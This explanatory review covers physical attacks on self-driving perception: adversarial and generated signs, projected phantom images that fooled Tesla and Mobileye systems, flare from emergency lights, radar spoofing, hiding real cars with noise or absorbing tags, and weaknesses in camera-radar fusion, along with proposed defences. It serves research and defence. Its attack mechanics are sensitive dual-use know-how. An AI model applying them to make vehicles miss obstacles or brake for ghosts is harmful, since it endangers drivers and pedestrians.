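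Speed matters for the same reason. A sign that the camera can read from 30 m stays in range for about 13 seconds at 5 mph, but only 1.5 seconds at 45 mph. The slow test therefore gave the software about nine times as many chances to detect each sign. That probably made it harder to hide a real sign from the software than it would be in ordinary traffic, and easier to get it to accept a false one.

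A designer could make it harder for a false sign to fool the car by requiring three detections in a row before the car accepts a sign. If a false sign has a 10 percent chance of being detected at each of 20 independent moments, this rule cuts the chance that the car accepts it from 88 percent to under 2 percent. But if an attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding a real sign at each moment, the rule raises the chance that the car misses the sign from 12 to 98 percent, because one detection is no longer enough. The better rule may differ between stop signs and speed limit signs.

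### Generated images that pass for signs

False signs have since worked very well on two production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe their method, DiffSign, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. It uses an image generator to make pictures that a network classifies as a traffic sign but that are meant to look like a logo or graffiti to people. The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and drove each car past ten times per scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side.

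An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. The cars showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning on 97 percent of the passes. Two of the researchers had also worked on Wang and colleagues' study, and the team followed its advice to move the car away after each pass and make sure its memory was clear, so that one detection could not be counted several times.

Several differences probably explain why this result is so far from 6.67 percent. Ma and colleagues tested only false signs, which benefit from memory, and they used different cars and signs. Their images also transfer much better between detectors. In a simulated comparison on eight detectors, SIB, one of the three older methods that Wang and colleagues had tried, succeeded 98.6 percent of the time against the network it was designed for but averaged only 17 percent across all eight. DiffSign averaged 82.7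 percent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two types of sign are a small sample.

The researchers do not know exactly why the images transfer so well, but one of their experiments suggests a possible reason. They made versions of a stop sign that each lacked one feature, and showed them to a detector and to 100 people. When the word "STOP" was missing, only 19 percent of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector still reported one in 82 percent of images. Changing the shape lowered the detector's rate further, to 62 percent, and changing the colour lowered it to 69 percent. Shape and colour are large features that remain recognisable at a distance and through a different camera, and different networks may well depend on them in similar ways.

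The disguise only partly worked. Of 121 people in another survey, 21 percent thought the generated images contained a real sign, compared with 90 percent for genuine signs. But only 41 percent thought the generated images were likely to appear in daily life. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could put up a copy of a real speed limit sign, which would also fool drivers.

DiffSign still succeeded 83, 58 and 44 percent of the time against three filters designed to detect adversarial patterns. The filter that stopped the most attacks also reduced the detection of genuine signs to 4 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest making networks give more weight to the text on a sign. This would help against posters without readable words but could create another weakness. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in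 which written commands on signs misled vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together. According to the article, this is not yet a danger to existing autonomous vehicles.

### Why laboratory rates mislead

Part of the gap between laboratory results and results on cars comes from the networks that researchers choose to attack. Eykholt and colleagues built two small classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which later researchers adopted as standard targets. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found both significantly easier to fool than general-purpose networks and recommended testing new attacks on a wider range. Researchers still used LISA-CNN as a target after that, for example in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025). AdvWT, a 2026 method that makes signs look naturally worn, nearly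 always fooled small networks, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Its developers tested the physical version by photographing printed signs.

Short test distances can also make an experiment unrepresentative. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used a real 35 mph sign with printed bars attached, photographed from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 m. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's defence did so in 12 of 16. The improvement is encouraging, but a car at 50 km/h covers 4.58 m in a third of a second, so it would have to read the sign from much farther away.

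*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested an infrared display placed in front of traffic signs, using a car driven at up to 10 km/h. The researchers recorded the signs with their own camera, which had no infrared filter, and used research networks to read them. The results show that the attack can work despite some motion, but provide little evidence about whether it would work against a carmaker's camera and software.

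Laboratory results can also make a production system look safer than it is. McAfee's own classifier still read the sign correctly with stickers in random places and misread it only with several stickers in particular positions, but the Mobileye camera misread the sign with one strip of tape. Ma and colleagues' false stop sign worked in only 47.8 percent of frames at night, but a car that stores the signs it detects would probably register it on nearly every approach.

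A laboratory rate can show that a weakness exists, and tests on many networks help predict which attacks will transfer. But laboratory results cannot give the chance that a particular car will miss a stop sign, because that depends on the car's own network, its memory and how many detections it requires. To measure that chance, researchers must drive the actual car past the sign many times at normal speeds and count misses per pass instead of per frame. They would also have to repeat the test after software updates, which can change any of those factors.

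They would also need to record what the car does. On the two production cars, Ma and colleagues measured only whether the sign appeared on a display. In a separate computer simulation, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. The older attacks never stopped the simulated car, partly because it recognised their false signs too late. SIB, for example, worked only within about 15 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about one second.

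## Projected images and flashing lights

A projector or video screen can show a car an image of a sign or a person for a fraction of a second, without leaving a sticker or poster behind. In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made a Tesla brake for these images, even though the car had a forward radar. Some of them later studied the opposite error, in which the flashing lights on a parked police car or ambulance can stop a network from detecting the vehicle.

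### Why a flat picture looks solid

A 15 cm picture of a stop sign on a screen 6 m away appears the same size to a camera as a real 75 cm sign 30 m away. A detector trained on images of real objects learns their outlines, edges and colours, and a good picture reproduces these. If the training images contain no projections labelled as fake, training does not teach the network to tell them from real objects. The Ben-Gurion team found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used public detector, identified photographs of people in advertisements as pedestrians.

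A car's movement can help it tell a flat picture from a real scene. Suppose a real pedestrian stands 20 m ahead, with a building another 20 m behind. After the car drives 5 m, the pedestrian's image is 33 percent larger and the building's is 14 percent larger. If both are in a picture on a wall 20 m away, both grow by 33 percent. Real road signs are also flat, so to check a sign, the software has to compare it with its surroundings.

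Pictures on the road surface also have the wrong proportions. To a camera 1.4 m above the ground with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall standing 10 m away spans 170 pixels, while a figure 1.7 m long lying on the road at that distance spans about 20. An attacker can stretch the picture to correct this, but to imitate a child 1 m tall, the figure would have to reach from 10 m to 35 m ahead of the camera. After the car had driven 5 m, the child would appear 1.17 m tall. Pictures stretched to look right from one viewpoint are called anamorphic. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that attacks using them on camera-based perception succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

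Radar and lidar can show that an object projected onto the road isn't there, because projected light adds no solid surface. But a billboard is solid, so it returns an echo whatever it displays. To reject an image of a stop sign on a billboard, the software must recognise that the sign is part of a larger surface or that a stop sign does not belong there.

### The Tesla and Mobileye tests

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3. They also tested the Mobileye 630, a camera and small display that drivers can add to an existing car. The device warns the driver but cannot brake.

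The team projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the HW 2.5 Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car detected a person and slowed to 14 mph. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) added a stop sign to half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. Autopilot, now running on HW 3, stopped the car in the road. The television stood in for a hacked billboard, so the test did not show how well the attack would work from the side of a motorway.

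The researchers put a projection screen 2 m in front of the Tesla and varied how long a stop sign appeared, to find the shortest exposure that worked. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 0.42 seconds, the time a car at 18 mph takes to travel 3.4 m. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye device. A driver could easily miss either image. If the software stores signs, as it did in most of the cars Wang and colleagues later tested, the car may still act on the sign after the image disappears.

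In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues drove a Renault Captur fitted with a Mobileye 630 towards projected speed limit signs at about 25 km/h. An exposure of 100 milliseconds could be enough for the device to read a sign. It read signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried. When they projected 21 unusual speed limits, it displayed a limit for six, reading 71 as 70 and 180 as 110, and ignored the other 15. They still concluded that incorrect speed limit signs were effective at misleading it. On a city street with a 30 km/h limit, a projector on a drone made it display 90 km/h.

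Mobileye denied there was a flaw, because the system had seen an image of a street sign and "this is good enough". That standard is reasonable for a device that only informs the driver, but not for one that controls the car's speed. Tesla declined to comment on how a car behaves after someone has changed its internal configuration, apparently because the team had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature. This objection may apply to some of the stop-sign results, but it does not explain why the car braked for a pedestrian.

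### Why radar did not prevent the braking

The Model X had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Nassi and colleagues concluded that when these sensors disagreed, the car treated the projected image as real. On the project page for *Phantom of the ADAS*, they attribute this to a probable "better safe than sorry" policy at Tesla. Tesla has not confirmed this, but there is a good reason for such a policy. Radar software often discards stationary objects, so a missing radar detection is weak evidence that nobody is standing in the road. A car that braked only when its camera and radar agreed would ignore the projected pedestrian, but it would also hit some real pedestrians. Nassi acknowledged this tradeoff, saying that "mitigating phantoms comes with a price".

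Radar could hardly have helped with the stop sign, because it cannot read signs. The car has to rely on its camera or check the sign against a map.

The tests also weaken the argument that radar would have prevented Tesla's phantom braking after 2021. Radar prevents false braking only if the software gives its readings priority over the camera's, and this car's software evidently did not.

Charlie Miller, then the lead autonomous vehicle security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, argued that lidar would have defeated the attack because it measures distance and does not detect what a billboard displays. He was probably right about the projected pedestrian. His argument is weaker for the stop sign, because a car with lidar still needs a camera to read signs, and the lidar would detect something solid where the sign appeared. Nassi and colleagues did not test a car with lidar.

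A picture can also hide a solid object. In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead, and the car hit it at 40 mph, according to 98.7 The River's *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road* (2025). A Lexus with lidar stopped. CBT News reported that critics objected to Rober's use of Autopilot instead of FSD, so another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD. InsideEVs reported that an older Model Y failed on every attempt. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped twice, but MotorBiscuit noted that those runs were in the evening, when different light may have made the wall easier to detect. These informal tests are too few to give a failure rate.

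### A detector made of four small networks

Nassi and colleagues proposed a detector called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. When the main network reports a road sign, four small networks each examine one aspect of it:

- **Context:** whether a sign belongs in that place, judged from the surroundings with the sign itself masked out.
- **Surface:** whether the sign has a realistic texture, without bricks or leaves showing through.
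- **Light:** whether its brightness is normal, since a projected sign usually emits more light than a real one reflects.
- **Depth:** how the sign and its surroundings shift between frames as the car moves.

A fifth network combines their internal results and decides whether the sign is real. Checking one sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor.

Nassi and colleagues report that GhostBusters caught 99.4 percent of the fake signs without rejecting a real one. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 percent. Adding GhostBusters cut the attack's average success rate against seven sign detectors from around 90 percent to under 1 percent.

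Those results probably overstate how well GhostBusters would work on the road. The researchers recorded real signs on city streets at night and fake ones on nine surfaces, then set aside a fifth of the images for testing, so the test images were probably much like the training images. The test was also too small to rule out occasional false alarms. If half of the 5,108 test images showed real signs, a detector that wrongly rejected one real sign in 1,000 would still have about an 8 percent chance of making no mistakes. A false alarm could cause the car to ignore a real stop sign. GhostBusters also checks only signs, so it would not have stopped the Tesla from braking for the projected pedestrian.

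### What flashing lights do to detection

Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the emergency vehicles' flashing lights could have contributed. An earlier version of the work called the effect EpileptiCar.

Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights, which were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. They ran four public detectors, YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, on every frame. The confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, and three detectors' scores fell below 0.4 at times. SSD's score was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one with them on. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, detection of the car would repeatedly stop and resume.

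The cause is flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the image. In one test, Faster R-CNN's confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the flashing lights measured the same frequency. At 30 m/s, a car travels 23 m during each cycle.

The effect was strongest in the dark. In a series of videos taken as daylight faded, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest light and 0.59 in darkness, which would still pass a threshold of 0.5. The effect also varied with the type of light, as one set of blue lights hardly affected Faster R-CNN, but a red and blue set pushed its score below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames.

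The researchers found similar swings in footage from seven driver-assistance products. Two were level 2 systems, from Tesla and an unnamed manufacturer, and five were dashboard cameras with warning functions. But the researchers tested only the products' cameras, because they ran public detectors on the footage instead of the manufacturers' own software.

Three public tracking programs failed to bridge the gaps between detections. A carmaker could set its tracker to retain a stationary vehicle for longer, but this would also prolong false detections. The distance tests went no farther than 30 m. A car at 30 m/s covers that in one second, so its software would have to detect a parked ambulance from several times that distance for the car to stop in time.

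### A remedy called Caracetamol

Feldman and colleagues propose a remedy called Caracetamol, which processes each frame twice. A network removes the flare and passes the cleaned image to a copy of the detector that has had extra training on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. The original detector also examines the unaltered frame, and the software combines both sets of detections, so the system keeps everything it would have found without the remedy. The table gives results on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles for the flare remover and the retrained detector together.

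| Detector | Average confidence, original | Average confidence, with remedy | Scores above 0.5, original | Scores above 0.5, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

For YOLOv3, removing the flare without retraining the detector lowered the average slightly, to 0.48, and retraining alone raised it only to 0.54. The flare remover added about 5 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics processor. Three of the four existing flare-removal methods the team tried took more than 40 milliseconds, too slow for a camera running at 30 frames a second.

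The evaluation measured confidence in real vehicles but not how often the system detected vehicles that were not there. This omission matters because a system that accepts detections from two networks can also accept false detections from either.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Feldman and colleagues caution that their findings may not explain the Tesla crashes. They had no access to Tesla's detectors, the crash footage or the detectors' output before impact. They also note that driver distraction had already been identified as a primary cause, and that radar's failure to detect the parked vehicles still needs explaining. Since the effect mainly occurs in the dark, it is unlikely to explain any daylight crash.

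The US regulator, NHTSA, has given some support to the idea that flashing emergency lights can interfere with driver-assistance systems. In a statement quoted in WIRED's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, it said it knew of some systems that had not responded appropriately when emergency lights were flashing. It did not name the systems or say that the lights had caused a crash.

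Tesla told the researchers that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. But an ambulance with its lights on is an ordinary part of traffic, and a car must be able to detect it even when there is no attacker. Someone could also set up emergency lights beside a road to hide a nearby obstacle from passing cars. For that to cause a crash, the driver would usually have to miss the obstacle too.

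A projected pedestrian or a stop sign hidden in an advertisement is much more likely to be deliberate. Investigators have not traced any publicly known crash to such a projection. Nassi and colleagues argue that these attacks leave no physical evidence at the scene, so an unexplained stop could in principle have been caused by one. But the image has to reach the car's camera to work, so if the car saved its video, an investigator could find it in the frames.

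## False signals aimed at car radar

A picture projected onto the road reflects no radio waves, so it cannot make a radar detect an obstacle. But radar calculates distance and speed from the timing and phase of radio signals, and an attacker can transmit signals with false timing or change how a real object reflects the radar's signals. Researchers have made radars detect nonexistent cars, miss real ones, and measure the wrong distance or speed.

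### From chirp to detected object

A car radar's chirps climb in frequency at a steady rate S, and the beat frequency f, the difference between the outgoing chirp and its echo, gives the range:

R = c · f / 2S.

The radar therefore measures a frequency and converts it to a delay. If an echo seems to arrive 100 nanoseconds late, the radar places the object 15 m too far away, because radio waves travel 30 m in that time and the radar halves the distance to account for the round trip. If the chirp climbs 10 MHz every microsecond, that delay raises the beat frequency by 1 MHz. An attacker can cause the same error without delaying anything by lowering the frequency of the returning signal by 1 MHz. Raising it by the same amount makes the object appear 15 m closer, which an added delay could not do.

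A street returns many echoes at once, so the mixed signal contains many beat frequencies. A Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its component frequencies, sorts the echoes by distance. A second transform sorts them by speed, using the change of phase across a burst of chirps. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) gives 256 chirps as a typical burst. The result is a grid with one cell for each combination of distance and speed. If each chirp covers a band of frequencies B, the radar can separate two objects by distance only if their distances from it differ by at least c/(2B), where c is the speed of light. For a band of 1 GHz, that is 15 cm.

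The radar then has to identify which cells contain an object. A common rule, constant false alarm rate detection, compares each cell with the average of its neighbours. If the neighbours average 1 unit and the rule requires ten times the average, the threshold is 10 units, and an echo of 50 units counts as a detection. Using the local average keeps a cluttered roadside from filling the grid with false detections. The software then groups nearby detections into objects and discards isolated ones as noise.

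### Adding, hiding and moving an object

An attacker can add a ghost object by sending the radar a slightly delayed copy of its own chirps. The copy's frequency has to rise at the same rate, and the copy has to start at almost exactly the right moment. Car radars filter out beat frequencies above 10 to 20 MHz, so a copy of the example chirp has no effect if it starts more than a microsecond or two late. Within that window, a timing error of 20 nanoseconds moves the ghost by 3 m.

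The attacker gives the ghost a speed by shifting the phase of the copied signal a little further with each chirp. At 77 GHz, with chirps 20 microseconds apart, an extra tenth of a cycle per chirp changes the apparent speed by about 10 m/s. The same technique can make a real car appear to brake or accelerate.

An attacker can hide a real object by filling the cells around its echo with noise, which raises the detection threshold, without having to cancel the echo itself. If the neighbours of the 50-unit echo rise from 1 unit to 8, the threshold rises from 10 to 80 and the radar no longer detects the echo. An attacker who hides a car this way and adds a ghost somewhere else makes the car appear to have moved.

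The attacker's signal also weakens less with distance than the echo. The radar's signal spreads out on the way to the object, and the echo spreads out on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. The attacker's signal travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. Doubling the distance to both the object and the attacker makes the echo 16 times weaker but the false signal only 4 times weaker.

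In Hunt and colleagues' simulations, hiding became much more effective for targets about 25 m away, where the attacker's signal was roughly as strong as the echo. A car braking hard, at 8 m/s², can stop from 50 km/h within 25 m but needs about 56 m from 108 km/h, so an attack of that strength would be much more dangerous on a motorway than in a town.

### Tests with physical radars

Many early attacks were unrealistic because the researchers already knew the radar's settings or connected their equipment to it by cable. In *mmSpoof* (2023), Vennam, Jain and colleagues avoided having to match the radar's timing by returning its own chirps with an altered frequency. They mounted a research radar on a Toyota Camry and placed the attacking device on a tripod. The radar worked at 24 GHz, an older car-radar band. While the car was moving, they tried to add 30 m to the measured distance and 2 m/s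 to the measured speed. A lidar supplied the true values. The median error was 1.8 percent for distance and 2.7 percent for speed. Other tests, with both devices stationary, covered distances from 30 to 100 m.

Vennam and colleagues report a median "success rate" of 98.23 percent for distance, which measures how close the false reading came to the intended one, not how often a car would have braked. Their device cannot change the direction of the signal, so the false object always appears in line with the attacker. This does not prevent an attacker in the car ahead from making that car appear to brake suddenly.

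Hunt and colleagues' device measures several of the radar's bursts to work out its settings, then transmits its own chirps. In one test, the device was 15 m from the victim radar while a real car drove away at about 9 m/s. The radar stopped detecting the car as soon as the attack began, when the car was 50 m away. In a second test, the radar stopped detecting the departing car and showed an approaching one instead. The team then put the device in the boot of a moving car, and a radar in another vehicle showed that car as approaching while it was pulling away.

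Across 100 trials, 90 percent of the ghosts appeared within 9.7 m of the intended distance and 1.8 m/s of the intended speed. But the equipment worked at 1.5 GHz, about a fiftieth of a modern car radar's frequency, and the target was a programmable radio set up to act as a radar. In simulations of full-scale car radars, the distance error for the same share of attacks fell to about 1.1 m. Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* describes the system as able to fool automotive radar into reporting almost anything, which goes well beyond what the physical tests showed.

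Other researchers had already attacked real car radars. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (Ordean and Garcia, 2022) describes a wireless attack at 76 to 78 GHz that created several moving ghosts at chosen angles and used noise to remove physical objects. This work came more than a year before the hiding attack that Hunt and colleagues describe as the first. More recently, Xiao, Zhou and Yan, in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, placed simulated ghosts with average errors of 0.45 m in distance and 2.67° in angle. At 50 m, that angular error shifts a ghost sideways by 2.3 m, enough to put it on the edge of the wrong lane.

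The *mmSpoof* and *MadRadar* tests measured only the output of the radar, which was not connected to any brakes. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, mentions earlier tests on a Tesla Model S and a Lincoln MKZ, but tests on whole cars are uncommon. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing as one of the main gaps in research on perception attacks in general.

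### Materials that absorb or redirect the signal

An attacker can also mislead radar without transmitting anything. In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) made tags that absorb radar waves, reflect them strongly or change their polarisation, the direction in which the wave's electric field oscillates. Absorbing tags hide an object, while the other two can create false objects or distort measurements. In tests in 20 environments, the team reported success rates of up to 97 percent for false distances, 96 percent for false angles and 91 percent for false speeds.

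In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues placed a metal reflector 4 m from a radar, which registered a clear peak at that distance. When they put an absorbing tag in front of the reflector, the peak disappeared.

Hiding a car at road distances is harder. Because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, an absorber that cut a car's echo to 1 percent of its normal strength would shorten the radar's detection range by a factor of only about three, for example from 200 m to 63 m. The absorbing material in *MetaWave* is rated for 18 to 40 GHz, so it may work less well against the 77 GHz radars in newer cars.

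### When a neural network interprets the echoes

Imaging radars, the 4D radars with many antennas, produce a much denser grid, with a cell for every combination of distance, horizontal angle, height and speed. A grid with 256 distances, 100 directions, 30 heights and 64 speeds has about 49 million cells. A fixed threshold discards faint echoes, even if together they form the outline of a car. A neural network can learn to recognize such patterns. It can also learn to recognize the echo of a walking person, which is spread over several speed cells because the arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso.

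*RADE-Net* (2026) applies a network to this kind of data to detect objects in bad weather with radar alone. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024) describes a trained detector that replaces the threshold rule at an earlier stage, when the radar turns its measurements into a point cloud. Networks can also label an object as a car, a pedestrian or a motorcycle, which a threshold on signal strength cannot do.

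But a radar that depends on a network also makes errors that come from its training. If the training data contain few overturned lorries, the network may fail to recognise one despite a strong echo. Labels can also introduce errors. *RADE-Net* notes that some public radar datasets took their labels from camera images. If the camera missed a pedestrian in the dark and nobody corrected the label, training would teach the radar network to ignore that pedestrian's echo. The car's camera and radar would then be more likely to miss the same people.

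A learned radar detector can also be vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) hid a car from such a detector by attaching two objects disguised as car signs. The objects, which cost about $10 each, are covered in small metal tiles at different angles, which change how much of the signal returns to the radar from each spot. The network had learned to recognise cars partly from the strength of the echoes at particular spots, so changing a few of those echoes was enough to hide the car. In physical tests, the objects kept the car hidden as the radar approached with a 93 percent success rate, and they worked against different backgrounds.

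Two signs cover only a small part of a car, and the rest still reflects radio waves. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* notes that the attack may not work on radars that detect objects without a neural network. But Zhu and colleagues found that older attacks, which transmitted signals, could change the raw measurements but could not effectively fool the network that interpreted them. A designer could therefore keep the threshold rule alongside the network. If the rule detected a large, solid object where the network detected nothing, the car could slow down, though it would also slow down for more bridges and manhole covers.

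### A transmitter compared with a printed sheet

Anyone with a printer can copy a poster that fools a camera, and the poster needs no power to work on any passing car with the same weakness. An attack that transmits false radar signals is much harder to carry out. Hunt and colleagues estimate that the equipment to raise their prototype to car-radar frequencies would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The attacker also has to match the settings of the target car's radar, which may differ from those of the next car.

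Another difficulty for an attacker is staying in the radar's beam. In *Who is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) could make a radar report four false obstacles at once, but only from within about 10° of the direction the radar faced. An attacker could therefore stand up to 8.8 m to the side at a distance of 50 m, but only 2.6 m at 15 m. A roadside attacker would leave the beam as the car came close, while an attacker in the car ahead would stay in it.

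Passive objects need no electronics or timing, and once designed, the *TileMask* signs are nearly as easy to use as a poster. Designing them is the difficult part because the design depends on how radar waves reflect from the car and how the network responds. One advantage of transmitted signals over posters is that a driver cannot see them.

### How the defences fared

The obvious defence against a copied chirp is to make the next chirp hard to predict. Hunt and colleagues tested a simple version that slightly randomised the start of each burst, typically making it a microsecond early or late. A microsecond corresponds to 150 m of range, so a ghost timed for the expected start would jump about between bursts. The defence worked against ghosts but not against the hiding attack. The team's device detected the randomisation and spread its noise over a much larger range of distances and speeds,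 and the radar still missed the real car. Hunt and colleagues wrote that no car radar on sale supported such randomisation.

Random timing is less effective against *mmSpoof*, because its device returns whatever chirp the radar has just sent. For the same reason, the attack can also evade a defence in which the radar briefly stops transmitting and listens for signals that continue. Vennam and colleagues acknowledge that the radar could still defeat their method by changing its chirps faster than the attacker can measure them, for example by giving each one a different slope, but this would make the radar's processing considerably more complex.

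The software can also reject objects that move in impossible ways. A crude false object might suddenly appear 10 m ahead, or its measured speed might not match its change in distance. But Komissarov and Wool, in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021), simulated an emergency stop in which speed and distance matched throughout. The distance fell from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds, with a deceleration of 10 m/s², which is possible for a car with anti-lock brakes. Their experiment linked two programmable radios by cable, so it avoided the difficulties of aim and timing. Checking for plausible motion is probably more useful when combined with random timing, which makes a smooth false track much harder to produce.

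Checking whether an echo's strength fits its distance has a similar weakness. A nearby car should return a stronger echo than a distant one, but Vennam and colleagues' device adjusts its power to suit the false distance. Adding a second radar in another frequency band would make the system harder to fool, since a real car would appear on both radars and their 24 GHz ghost on only one. They also expect high-resolution imaging radar with suitable software to detect that a ghost is not shaped like a car, although they did not test this.

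### Interference between ordinary cars

Radars can also interfere with each other by accident. Most car radars share the frequencies between 77 and 81 GHz, with loose rules and no coordination. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) reports that the industry does not consider this interference critical today but expects it to become a problem as more cars carry radar.

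When two radars interfere, similar chirps can create ghost objects, while different chirps usually raise the background noise. If the noise doubles, a radar that could detect a certain car at 200 m will detect it only out to about 168 m. Randomising the chirps makes two radars less likely to match for long, so it can replace some ghosts with extra noise. That reduces false braking but leaves less time to react to a distant car. The industry has also proposed using new frequencies around 140 GHz, which would give the growing number of radars more room.

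## Whether a second kind of sensor makes up for camera errors

A radar or lidar can detect an obstacle that fog, glare or darkness hides from a camera, but whether the car brakes depends on how its software combines the sensors' data. Engineers use two main designs. In a merged design, one neural network turns data from all the sensors into a single list of objects. In a design with separate channels, each sensor or group of sensors has its own software and its own list, and another program compares the lists.

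Merging helps when all the sensors work. A faint shape in the image and a few weak radar echoes from the same spot may each be too uncertain to count as a pedestrian, but a network that receives both can learn that together they usually indicate one. Separate channels would discard both clues. Merging is a disadvantage when one of the sensors is wrong.

### Five camera-radar networks with disturbed data

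In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five published networks that merge camera and radar data. They used nuScenes, a public collection of sensor recordings from real traffic. Two of the networks, CRN and RADIANT, detect objects. The other three estimate the distance to each point in the image. The researchers altered either the front camera's images or the radar data, never both at once, and compared the results with those from unaltered recordings.

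Zhou and colleagues disturbed the camera images in eight ways: three kinds of general blur, which resemble dust or dirt on the lens, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens held in front of the camera. Motion blur can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause it, as earlier researchers did by aiming sound at a camera's image stabiliser. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the radar data by giving points the wrong distances, adding false points or removing real ones. They did this by editing recorded data, without transmitting any radar signals.

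They scored the two detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. For one type of object, the average precision is roughly the average of one value per real object. The network's detections are ranked from most to least confident, and each object's value is the share of detections that are correct, counting from the top of the ranking down to the one that found the object. Objects the network never finds count as zero. If a scene has four cars and the ranked detections are right, right, wrong and right, the values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, which average 0.69. The mean average precision is the average over cars, pedestrians and the other types.

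The table gives CRN's results at the highest strength tested, for two of the camera disturbances and all three radar ones.

| Disturbance | Clean score | Disturbed score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.473 | 0.354 | −25% |
| Extra lens in front of the camera | 0.473 | 0.366 | −23% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 0.575 | 0.530 | −8% |
| False radar points added, 50% | 0.575 | 0.537 | −7% |
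| Radar points removed, 70% | 0.575 | 0.559 | −3% |

CRN's clean score differs between the camera and radar tests, so only the drops in score are comparable, and only roughly. CRN's score rose slightly, to 0.582, when the researchers added 10 percent false radar points, so very small differences mean little.

A drop of 25 percent may understate how much detection worsened in front of the car. The nuScenes cars have six cameras facing in all directions, and Zhou and colleagues altered only the front one. At full strength, six of the eight camera disturbances left CRN with almost the same score, between 0.353 and 0.358. The front image was probably useless by then, and the remaining score came from the other five cameras. If so, the undisturbed radar did very little to help CRN detect the objects ahead.

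The networks that estimate distance lost more accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report that even the weakest vertical blur raised the error by 251 percent, but that figure is for the worst affected of the three networks, Cam&mmWave, whose average error grew from 2.0 to 7.2 m. The same blur roughly doubled DORN's error and raised RC-PDA's by less than half. Removing 70 percent of the radar points raised Cam&mmWave's error only from 2.04 to 2.09 m.

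### Why the radar gave so little protection

CRN works almost as well without radar, so it probably makes little use of the radar data. If so, the radar cannot help much when the camera fails.

To see why, suppose a much simplified network scores each object as 0.9 times the camera's evidence plus 0.1 times the radar's, and reports anything above 0.3. A car that scores 0.8 on both sensors gets 0.8 in total. Without the radar, the total is 0.72 and the network still reports the car. Without the camera, it is 0.08 and the network misses the car. With equal weights, the total would be 0.4 whichever sensor failed, so the network would still report the car. But a radar ghost that scored 0.8 on the radar and 0 on the camera would also get 0.4, and the self-driving car would brake for it.

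Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. The detectors commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This removes many ghosts, but it also removes the echo from a real car that the camera has missed. Training probably reinforces this reliance on the camera, because learning to use radar improves a network's results very little if the camera is almost never blinded in the training data.

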